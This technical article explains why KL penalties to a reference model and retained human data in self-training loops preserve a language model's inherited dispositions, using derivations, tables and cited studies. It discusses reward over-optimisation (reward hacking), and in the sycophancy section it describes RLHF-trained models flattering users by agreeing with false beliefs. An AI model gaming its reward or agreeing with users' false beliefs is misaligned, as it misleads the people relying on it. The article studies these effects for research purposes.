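# Why anchoring a self-trained model does not remove the dispositions it started with

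## What is anchoring in self-training, and what is it meant to prevent?

Anchoring means holding a language model close to a fixed starting point while developers train it further. Developers either penalise the model for moving away from a frozen copy of itself or keep human-written text in the training data. Both methods matter most when a model learns from its own output, because mistakes in that output can pass into the next version and grow there.

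A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. It learns to do this in pretraining, from a very large body of text, mostly from the web. A pretrained model continues a passage in whatever way its data make likely, which includes made-up facts and abuse. Post-training turns it into an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known early recipe, which produced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3, a pretrained model, to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning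 to raise the probability of answers that the reward model scored highly.

The ranking and reinforcement steps can repeat. Ouyang and colleagues describe collecting new rankings on the current best model, then using them to train a new reward model and a new assistant. This repetition is a self-training loop. In each round, the model generates responses, people or a reward model select among them (this is curation), and training makes the selected responses more likely. The resulting model generates the material for the next round. Some loops have no selection, as when a developer pretrains a new model on web text that older models wrote. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, treat training from scratch and repeated fine-tuning of a pretrained model as the same loop.

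A self-training loop passes on habits as well as skills. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain situations, measured by the share of responses that show it. A model can have a disposition without wanting anything. For example, Ouyang and colleagues measured the disposition to fabricate on tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only what is in the prompt. GPT-3 made up information in 41% of cases and InstructGPT in 21%. An inherited disposition is one already present in the initial model or the original corpus before the loop begins. Drift is the change in a disposition relative to its level in the anchor. If the anchor fabricates in 21% of cases, a later model that fabricates in 24% has drifted by three percentage points, and one with no drift still fabricates in 21%.

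### The reference model

The frozen copy is the reference model, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning the developer maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response, $r$ the reward, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

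$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is not symmetric. For example, suppose responses are sorted only by whether they show a disposition. If the reference model shows it 10% of the time and the trained model 50%, the divergence is about 0.51 (in natural logarithms). If the two rates are swapped, it is about 0.37.

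The penalty strength, $\beta$, determines how much the objective subtracts from the reward for a given distance from the starting model (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). At $\beta = 0$, the objective depends only on expected reward and no longer on the starting model (*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). In practice, developers usually apply the penalty token by token. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they estimate it from the difference between the trained and starting models' log-probabilities at each token, and usually add the reward once, at the end of the response.

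Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning but keeps the anchor. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the same objective, whose exact solution lets one write the reward in terms of the ratio between the trained model's probabilities and the reference model's. They put that ratio into a standard formula for human preferences. What remains is a loss on pairs of responses, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$:

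$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Training pushes the model to raise the preferred response's probability, relative to the reference model, by more than it raises the rejected response's. The loss has no separate penalty term, but it measures both probabilities relative to the reference model.

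### Reward over-optimisation

The penalty exists because a reward model only approximates human judgement, and a language model optimised hard enough against it finds bad responses that score well. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid the cost of human labels, they used one large reward model, which they called the gold standard, in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels and then optimised language models against the proxies. As training raised the proxy score, the gold score first rose and then fell. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed $d(a - b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. That curve peaks at $\log d = a/b - 1$, beyond which more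 optimisation lowers the gold score.

Staying close to the starting point should therefore help, and Ouyang and colleagues added their penalty for this reason. Rafailov and colleagues also argue that the reward model is accurate only near the text it learned from, and they add that the penalty keeps responses varied. But when Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. The penalty made the model stop sooner but did not improve the score at a given distance, so its effect was like that of ending training early. They set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning runs, though they warned that the result might be sensitive to training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in DPO-type methods, which fit the same curve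 when GPT-4's verdicts stood in for true quality.

Training on human preferences still typically includes the penalty, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026). Its use is more mixed in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a sum is right, replaces the reward model and leaves less of a flawed judge to exploit. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites a 2024 paper for 0.04 as a common value of $\beta$ there, but its own standard recipe has no penalty, and it adds one with $\beta = 1$ as a stress test. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) therefore goes too far in stating that all the variants keep a fixed reference model. Textbooks and academic experiments are only indirect evidence of what the largest developers do with their newest models.

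The anchor can also change during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that periodically resetting the reference model to the model as trained so far worked better than weakening the penalty, either from the outset or on a schedule. With resets, the model can end up far from where it started, because the penalty limits only how far it moves between resets.

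### Retained human data

The second anchor is meant to prevent a different problem, model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) described this as a degenerative process in which the text that one generation of models produces pollutes the training set of the next. They proposed preserving access to the original data and keeping a supply of new text that language models did not write.

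Researchers do not all mean the same thing by "collapse", however. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, including error that grows without limit, shrinking variety, and the loss of rare material. These effects can occur separately, and they can have different causes even when they occur together. In one standard demonstration, a researcher fits a bell curve to some data, samples from the fit, fits a new curve to the samples, and repeats the process. The variety shrinks to nothing, but the error grows without limit because the fitted average wanders away from the true one. This wandering is at least as relevant to the study of dispositions as the loss of variety, since the rate of a behaviour is also an average. Rare material is lost first. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*,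 Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) showed that the number of training rounds before a word disappears grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred in the original corpus.

Whether any of this happens depends on what the developer does with the old data, and there are three basic arrangements.

- **Replace.** Each round's training set consists only of the latest model's output. There is no anchor.
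- **Accumulate.** The original data stay, and each round's output joins them. If every round adds as much text as there was at the start, the human share (the fraction of training data that is retained human data) falls to a half after one round and a tenth after nine.
- **Mix at a fixed human share.** Each round trains on a set proportion of human text, say 30%, and fills the rest with synthetic text. In symbols, the data in round $t$ follow $h\,D_0 + (1-h)\,p_t$, where $h$ is the human share, $D_0$ the human distribution and $p_t$ the current model's.

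Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the first two. They pretrained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories, had each model write a new collection of the same size, and trained a fresh model on the result. Error on held-out stories rose with each round when the new stories replaced the old, but stayed level or fell when they were added to the old. Accumulating also gives later models more text, so the team ran a control in which the training set grew to the same size but contained only synthetic stories. Those models still got worse, though more slowly, which showed that the original stories, and not just the extra text, had kept error from rising.

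Theory from 2025 and 2026 mostly agrees, with conditions. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, proved that an accumulating loop can stay close to the truth even as the human share shrinks towards zero, provided that the models are mathematically smooth and each round has enough samples. They also built families of models that break those conditions and collapse almost at once, even with the original data still in the training set. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied repeated fitting of bell curves where each new batch contains some fresh real data. Any fixed positive share of real data is enough in the long run, but once more than half of each batch is synthetic, the estimate of the average approaches the truth more slowly than it could. As the synthetic fraction nears one, it does so arbitrarily slowly.

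*Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) has the most demanding result. It models a system that chooses among $n$ possible outputs and derives a ratio of human to synthetic data that guarantees the system settles near a stable point. Earlier work used straight-line distance, under which almost any two distributions look close when $n$ is large, and suggested that a ratio proportional to $n$ would make the error shrink like $1/n$. With a distance suited to probabilities, the same guarantee takes a ratio that grows somewhat faster than $n^{2.5}$. No developer could supply that much human data for a language model, which has an enormous range of possible outputs. But the theorem shows only that this amount is enough, not that less would fail, and far less has been enough in experiments with real models.

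On balance, keeping human data prevents the worst forms of collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that several of the best-known scenarios are easy to avoid because they depend on developers deleting all earlier data after each round. But they consider the threat to rare material real.

### InstructGPT and its pretraining mix

InstructGPT used both anchors. Besides the penalty for leaving the fine-tuned model, its objective contained a term, with weight $\gamma$, that rewarded the model for continuing to predict pretraining text well. This term was meant to offset a side effect of reinforcement learning, which had made the model worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing in pretraining text reversed much of this decline and even took the model past GPT-3 on one of the tests. Increasing the penalty's weight $\beta$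 instead lowered reward considerably, and performance on two reading tests never fully recovered.

Ouyang and colleagues caution that bringing pretraining data back in "may make certain undesirable behaviors more likely for some tasks" if the data contain those behaviours, and they suggest filtering toxic content out of the pretraining mix. This was a conjecture, and they report no experiment that isolates the effect. They found that InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on two tests of social stereotypes. This is only weak support for the caution, because training on the labellers' rankings may have done little to reduce stereotypes in the first place.

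This caution applies to both anchors, because each limits change from a starting point without measuring whether that point is good. The KL divergence is computed only from two sets of probabilities. If a reference model fabricates in half its answers, then (with the two classes of response used above) a model that fabricates in 40% gets the same penalty as one that fabricates in 60%. The theorems about retained data don't depend on whether the data is good either. Marchi and colleagues note that by "human data" they mean data from any fixed outside distribution, whatever its origin. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for example, wrote the stories that kept Gerstgrasser and colleagues' models from collapsing.

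Cha and Cho observe that research on preference training has focused on how to tie a model to its reference and seldom on which reference model to use. When they anchored training to compressed models that had lost rare but wanted behaviours, those behaviours were hard to teach even with a strong reward. Unwanted behaviour that the reference model already has needs separate evidence, and studies such as *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) have begun to track social bias through self-training loops. Anchoring does not guarantee that an inherited disposition will survive. InstructGPT fabricated information about half as often as GPT-3 with both anchors in place, although some of that fall may have come from supervised fine-tuning, before the penalty applied. The pressure to change a disposition has to come from the reward or the choice of data, since the anchor resists both improvement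 and decay.

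## What does a penalty for leaving a reference model do to a disposition that model already has?

In an idealised model, a disposition that neither raises nor lowers reward ends training at exactly the rate it had in the reference model, whatever the penalty strength. If the disposition does affect reward, training changes its rate, but the final rate still depends on the starting one.

### The policy that maximises penalised reward

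Researchers call a model a policy when they treat it as a rule that assigns probabilities to responses. For one prompt $x$, the policy that maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. With this expression in place of $r$, the reference model's probabilities cancel and the objective becomes

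$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. The second is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only maximum. *EXACT* (2026) derives the same formula using Lagrange multipliers. The formula is much older than language models. Physicists know it as the Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution, and control theorists derived it in the 2000s. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

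The normaliser $Z$ cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\;e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$$

A response with zero probability in the reference model also has zero probability at the penalised optimum, however high its reward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every response some probability, so does the optimum. Language models compute token probabilities with a function that never returns exactly zero, so strictly speaking the penalised optimum cannot create a disposition from nothing or remove one completely. In practice, a response that the reference model produces once in a billion samples may never come up during training, and then its reward has no effect.

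### Two classes of response

Now sort the responses to a prompt into those that show a disposition and those that don't. Let $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the reference model's rate, and suppose that every response showing the disposition earns $r_1$ and every other response earns $r_0$. Adding up the probabilities in each class gives

$$\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{ref}}}+\frac{r_1-r_0}{\beta}$$

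The log-odds of a probability $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Training shifts the log-odds from the reference model's value by the reward gap divided by the penalty strength.

Take a disposition that the reference model shows in 20% of responses, which is odds of 0.25. With equal rewards, the shift is zero and the rate stays at 20% for every positive $\beta$. If responses with the disposition earn 1 less than the others, then at $\beta=0.5$ the odds fall by a factor of $e^{2}$, to 0.034, a rate of 3.3%. At $\beta=2$ they fall by a factor of only $e^{0.5}$, and the rate is 13.2%. The same calculation for other starting points gives:

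| Rate in the reference model | Equal rewards, any $\beta$ | Gap of 1 against, $\beta=2$ | Gap of 1 against, $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 3.1% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 20% | 13.2% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 37.8% | 11.9% |
| 80% | 80% | 70.8% | 35.1% |
| 95% | 95% | 92.0% | 72.0% |

A reward that nearly removes an uncommon disposition can leave a common one dominant. Reducing a disposition's rate to 1% takes a reward gap of about $3.2\beta$ if it starts at 20%, and about $7.5\beta$ if it starts at 95%.

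Weakening the penalty frees a model from its starting point only where rewards differ. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) studied the loss of variety in reinforcement learning, where many correct answers often earn the same reward. They point out that when rewards are equal, lowering the penalty's weight, $\beta$, does not make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one. Differences in reward act exponentially, so at $\beta=0.001$ even a small one leaves effectively a single answer. At $\beta=0$ there is no anchor, and every mixture of the top-scoring responses is equally good.

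Even a perfectly accurate reward does not cancel the reference model's influence. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, considered matters of opinion, where the aim might be for the model to reproduce the labellers' spread of views. If labellers split evenly between two answers and the reward model captures this exactly, the reward gap is zero. A reference model that gives one answer 80% of the time then produces a trained model that does the same. In general, the trained model's answers match the labellers' split only if $\beta=1$ and the reference model had no preference between the answers. Xiao and colleagues also proved that replacing the KL divergence with any other from a broad family of divergences does not remove the problem.

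One study sampled two responses per prompt from each of two open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference models' probabilities of one response relative to the other clustered near 0 and 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Length may be part of the reason, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which makes long responses much less likely. These figures compare individual responses, but a disposition covers many possible responses, so its rate can be moderate even when the probabilities for individual pairs are extreme.

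Dropping the reference model altogether has a drawback, because the reference model also encodes what normal text looks like. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for variety, OPT-1.3B's perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable the text is) was over 2,300, compared with about 7 with the penalty. The difference was far smaller for Llama-2-7B, whose perplexity was 7.15 without the penalty and 5.48 with it.

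### Rewards that vary within a class

Real rewards depend on many features of a response, and a disposition can rise because it tends to accompany something else that scores well. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the general rule. They write $\beta$ for the inverse of the penalty strength, so the formulas here convert their results. Let $g(x,y)$ be any bounded measure of behaviour, such as 1 if the response shows the disposition and 0 if not. The optimal policy's average of $g$ is the reference model's average of $g\,e^{r/\beta}$ divided by $Z$. Since $Z$ is itself the reference model's average of $e^{r/\beta}$, subtracting the original average of $g$ leaves a covariance:

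$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g]=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\big(g,\;e^{r/\beta}\big)$$

A behaviour becomes more common exactly when it has a positive covariance with $e^{r/\beta}$ among the reference model's own responses (their Theorem 1). If the covariance is zero, the behaviour's average does not change.

For a disposition that is either present or absent, with reference rate $p$, the right-hand side equals $p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)/Z$, where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ among responses with and without it. When the penalty is strong relative to the rewards, this is approximately

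$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\,\big(\bar r_1-\bar r_0\big)$$

where $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ are the average rewards of the two classes. In the earlier example with $p=0.2$ and $\beta=2$, the approximation predicts a fall of eight points, to 12%, close to the exact 13.2%. At $\beta=0.5$ it predicts a fall of 32 points from a rate of 20%, which is impossible, so it is useful only when the pressure from the reward is weak.

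The factor $p(1-p)$ is the variance of the behaviour in the reference model. It is largest at 50% and close to zero when the model almost always or almost never shows the disposition. Shapira and colleagues infer that a model that is confident of the facts whatever the user believes will hardly become more sycophantic. The same factor slows the correction of a disposition that the model nearly always shows. Neither effect holds when the reward gap is large relative to $\beta$. With a gap of 1 in its favour and $\beta=0.1$, a disposition that the reference model shows 1% of the time rises to 99.6%.

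The direction of change can also depend on $\beta$, because $e^{r/\beta}$ gives more weight to rare, very high rewards as the penalty weakens. Shapira and colleagues construct such a case. For example, suppose every response that agrees with a mistaken user earns 1, while one correction in ten earns 5 and the others earn 0. Agreement has the higher average reward, 1 against 0.5. If the reference model agrees half the time, training with a strong penalty of $\beta=10$ raises agreement slightly, to 50.9%. Training with $\beta=1$ lowers it to 14.7%, because the few corrections that earn 5 get much more weight.

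The Price equation in evolutionary biology is a similar result, relating the change in a trait to its covariance with fitness. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning. In one demonstration, a simple policy chose from a fixed list of actions, each with or without a trait. The reward function stayed the same across runs, but the link between the trait and the quality of an action varied. The trait became more common when it went with higher reward and rarer when it went with lower reward.

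### Sycophancy and the base rate

Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied, and try to explain why developers have often seen it increase after training on human preferences. They trace the increase to the people who compared the answers, whose choices led the learned reward to favour agreement over correction. Under the standard model of preferences, agreement has the higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds of choosing an agreeing answer over a correcting one are positive. Labellers can choose agreement most of the time without giving it the higher average reward, because a few agreeing answers that lose heavily can outweigh many that win narrowly.

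To see how common such gaps are, the team added a mistaken user suggestion or a challenge to a previous answer to trivia and other factual questions. They sampled 128 responses per prompt, half under an instruction to support the user and half under an instruction to be accurate, and scored them with public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, agreeing responses scored higher on average. The team acknowledge that some of the gap may reflect style, because the two instructions could also have changed how assertive or encouraging the answers sounded.

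They then tested whether these gaps predict behaviour, using a separate model and best-of-$N$ selection, which samples $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had received more reward and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. A version of that model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its fine-tuned starting point. This comparison is weaker evidence because it involves a single pair of models. The reported rates also combine all prompts, so it is unclear whether the increase came from those where agreement had received more reward.

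The proposed correction subtracts a fixed amount $\lambda$ from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. In the notation used here,

$$\lambda=\max\!\Big\{0,\;\beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}$$

If training would have increased sycophancy, this deduction brings the rate back to the reference model's. The result is the policy closest to the uncorrected optimum among those that do not exceed that rate. If training would have reduced sycophancy, $\lambda$ is zero. So if the reference model agrees with 20% of false beliefs, the corrected model does the same, or less if the original reward already discouraged it. A larger deduction would reduce sycophancy further. For example, deducting another $0.81\beta$ would halve a corrected rate of 20%. The team did not test their correction, which needs a reliable way to detect agreement during training, but they cite earlier work in which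 a similar deduction reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$ selection.

### Biased annotators and a balanced reference model

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, looked at preference labels that favour some irrelevant attribute of a response, such as its length or the name at the end. DPO treats each label as evidence of quality, so it teaches the model a bias that the annotators share. Bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO) gives annotator $k$ a bias parameter $\theta_k$, which represents the extra reward that this annotator sees in the attribute. The loss for one comparison becomes

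$$-\log\sigma\big(u+\theta_k\,\Delta\delta\big)$$

where $u$ is the expression inside $\sigma$ in the ordinary DPO loss, and $\Delta\delta$ is 1 if only the preferred response has the attribute, $-1$ if only the rejected one has it, and 0 otherwise. When bias already accounts for a win, the comparison changes the policy less. When a response wins in spite of the bias, it changes the policy more. Training fits the policy and the bias parameters together.

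Ferrara and colleagues planted a bias in preference data so that they would know its true size. They took 7,177 pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and signed most of them with first names from published lists that signalled a gender and a race. Sixty simulated annotators judged the pairs, with an average bias of about 1 in log-odds towards woman-coded names and towards black-coded names. The team trained Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, both with $\beta=0.1$. Each model's reference had first learned from answers signed at random, so it was close to balanced. The table gives the probability of each kind of name at the signature, averaged over three training runs for the trained models. The BA-DPO column is for the version with one bias parameter per attribute, shared by all annotators.

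| Model | Type of name | Reference | DPO | BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Woman-coded | 0.498 | 0.964 | 0.549 |
| 0.5B | Black-coded | 0.517 | 0.991 | 0.608 |
| 8B | Woman-coded | 0.465 | 0.967 | 0.492 |
| 8B | Black-coded | 0.521 | 0.986 | 0.555 |

DPO turned a nearly even choice into an almost certain one despite the penalty. BA-DPO removed 81 to 95% of the shift without lowering quality, as scored by a separate reward model. Adding a bias parameter for each annotator to the shared one barely changed the policy. Group-DRO, which is designed for disagreement between groups of annotators, removed only 4 to 18% of the shift because the annotators all shared most of the bias.

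The correction was less complete with real annotators. In MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified annotators, longer answers won most comparisons in which the lengths clearly differed. DPO lengthened the 0.5B model's answers by 96 tokens on average and the 8B model's by 68. BA-DPO removed about half of each increase. The right amount to remove is unknown because a longer answer is sometimes better.

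BA-DPO measures success as a return to the reference model's rate, so any tilt in the reference model remains. Ferrara and colleagues illustrate this with the 8B model. Its reference model signed with a woman-coded name at a rate of 0.465, and the trained model went to 0.49, "not to 0.50". This alone is weak evidence. The final rate is closer to 0.50 than to 0.465, and it rose because of planted bias that BA-DPO had failed to remove. A clearer test would start from a reference model with a rate such as 0.2 or 0.8. The paper's theorem about what preference labels can determine is the stronger argument for inheritance.

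### Why preference labels cannot fix the rate

Consider two copies of one answer, the first signed Emily Miller and the second Greg Miller. Let $a$ be the policy's tilt: $\beta$ times the change, relative to the reference model, in the log-odds of the first version over the second. Under BA-DPO, the log-odds that annotator $k$ prefers the first version are

$$a+\theta_k$$

Adding a constant $c$ to $a$ and subtracting it from every $\theta_k$ changes none of these sums. On all other pairs, the changes to the reward and the biases also cancel. The data therefore fit equally well if the attribute is worth more and the annotators are less biased, or the reverse. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the labels determine each annotator's bias relative to the others, provided shared comparisons link all the annotators. The labels don't determine the average bias or the rate at which the policy shows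 the attribute, because adding $c$ multiplies the policy's odds of showing it by $e^{c/\beta}$.

Ordinary DPO settles the question by assuming that every $\theta_k$ is zero. The labels then determine $a$, but $a$ is still a change from the reference model's log-odds, so the final rate still depends on where the model started. By default, BA-DPO starts training with the policy equal to the reference model and all biases at zero. The bias parameters have a much higher learning rate than the policy, so they absorb most of the shared preference and $a$ stays near zero. These starting values and learning rates, rather than the labels, keep the policy's rate near the reference model's.

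The developer can instead state a target rate $t$. If the current rate is $p$, the required change in tilt is

$$c(t)=\beta\left[\log\frac{t}{1-t}-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

At $\beta=0.1$, parity requires a change of only 0.014 for the 8B reference model at 0.465, but $-0.34$ for the DPO-trained model at 0.967.

The team tested this without annotators on the biased 0.5B model that DPO had produced. The model answered about 3,000 new prompts, and the team made pairs of answers that differed only in their signatures. They included each pair in both orders, so the labels favoured neither name, and added a fixed offset to the loss so that it was lowest at the desired tilt. The biased model was also the reference for this stage, but the anchor did not prevent change once the objective specified a rate. The probabilities of woman-coded and black-coded names fell from 0.96 and 0.99 to averages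 of 0.50 and 0.47.

These figures are probabilities over the whole list of names, and the answers the model wrote were less balanced. In the one run for which the team report this figure, 69% of sampled signatures still had a name coded as a black woman's, which is far from parity. The sampling settings favoured the most likely tokens, which concentrated the signatures on a few names. A target also makes sense only for attributes that have a fair value, which a signature may have but answer length does not. Ferrara and colleagues describe the choice between the reference model's rate and a stated target as normative.

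### Where real training departs from the formula

Xiao and colleagues state that the closed form assumes the model can represent any distribution over responses and training finds the exact optimum. Real training runs for a limited number of steps from the reference model and often stops well short of the optimum. In the planted-bias experiment, answers with woman-coded names beat otherwise identical answers at log-odds of 0.95. At $\beta=0.1$ the formula implies a shift of about 9.5 in the policy's log-odds, enough to make such names practically certain, but the 0.5B model shifted by about 3.3. In the target-rate experiment, the offset that is exact in theory left the two probabilities at 0.736 and 0.753 after 1,000 steps. The team reached 0.50 only after measuring the shortfall and increasing the offset.

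The penalty can stall training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes runs with verifiable rewards that stopped improving after a few hundred steps because the accumulated penalty dominated the objective. A recipe called ProRL avoids this by periodically resetting the reference model. A weak penalty, however, may not keep the model's outputs varied. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward itself pushes a model towards a single outcome and that the penalty only opposes this push, so developers have to tune it carefully. In practice, one of two equally rewarded behaviours may therefore displace the other, even though the theoretical optimum under the penalty keeps both in their original proportions.

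The formula also gives a separate solution for each prompt, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. An update that changes its answer to one question can change its answers to others, including ones where the reward favors no particular answer. Attributes can also affect each other. When Ferrara and colleagues corrected only for the gender-coded bias, black-coded names stayed at 0.986 and the correction removed 28% of the gender shift, compared with 89% when they corrected for both biases. The model had concentrated its signatures on names coded as black women's, so the uncorrected racial bias kept much of the gender bias in place. This was a single run, but two independent attributes with separate rewards would not interact in this way at the ideal optimum.

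Training can also affect two features differently even when the labels favour them equally. MultiPref's annotators favoured longer answers and answers with Markdown formatting about equally, at log-odds of 0.99 and 0.98. In the 0.5B model, DPO clearly lengthened the answers but raised the share with Markdown by only 3.5 percentage points, less than the uncertainty across runs. Fewer comparisons differed in formatting than in length (26% against 59%), so the model had fewer examples from which to learn the formatting preference.

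## What does keeping human-written data in every round do to a disposition the data already contain?

Keeping human-written text in every round pulls a disposition towards the rate at which it appears in that text. If the starting model shows the disposition more often than the text does, the excess fades. But the text also sets a minimum rate that selection against the disposition cannot get below, however strong it is.

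### The mixing recursion and its floor

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied loops in which people choose the outputs that go into the next training set. One of their examples is Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each request. Users enlarge the picture they like best, and a public dataset, JourneyDB, consists of these enlarged pictures. In the mathematical version, a person sees $K$ outputs and picks output $x_k$ with probability

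$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{r(x_j)}}$$

where $r$ is the reward. An output with a higher reward wins more often, but not always. The next model learns from a mixture of these winners and a fixed body of reference data. If it learns the mixture exactly, its distribution is

$$p_{t+1}(x)=h\,D_0(x)+(1-h)\,p_t(x)\,H_t(x)$$

This is the earlier fixed-share mixture of human data ($D_0$, with share $h$) and the current model's output ($p_t$), with one addition: $H_t(x)$, the factor by which curation makes output $x$ more or less common. It lies between 0 and $K$, since an output can at most win every comparison it enters. (Ferbach and colleagues use the ratio of synthetic to human data, $\lambda$, so their human share is $1/(1+\lambda)$.)

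Now take any pattern, such as a disposition, that appears in a fraction $q$ of the human data. Let $a_t$ be its rate in the model's outputs and $c_t$ its rate among the outputs that survive curation. Adding up the recursion over all outputs that show the pattern gives

$$a_{t+1}=h\,q+(1-h)\,c_t\;\ge\;h\,q$$

because $c_t$ cannot be negative. This floor does not depend on how many candidates people compare or how strict they are. There is also a ceiling, $hq+(1-h)$, because $c_t$ cannot exceed 1.

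Suppose human text makes up 30% of each round's training set and a tenth of that text shows the disposition. If curators remove every synthetic example of the disposition, the human text still leaves it in $0.3\times0.1$, or 3%, of the training set, and the next model shows it in 3% of its responses. Curators can remove those responses too, but the same human text goes back in and restores the 3%. To get below 3%, the developer has to change the human text or use less of it.

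### The starting model's excess

Without curation, $c_t=a_t$, and the recursion has the solution

$$a_t=q+(1-h)^t\,(a_0-q)$$

In the same example, a model that starts at 40% falls to 31% after one round and about 15% after five, and eventually settles at 10%. A model that starts below 10% rises towards it. If post-training had cut the disposition to 2% before the loop began, five uncurated rounds would raise it to 8.7%.

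The next table shows how the outcome depends on the human share when the disposition's rate is 10% in the human data and 40% in the starting model. The third column assumes that people choose among many candidates and that a response with the disposition has half the selection weight ($e^r$) of one without it.

| Human share | After five rounds with no curation | Final rate, half weight | Final rate, perfect curation |
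|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.7% | 1.8% | 1% |
| 30% | 15.0% | 4.7% | 3% |
| 50% | 10.9% | 6.7% | 5% |
| 90% | 10.0% | 9.5% | 9% |

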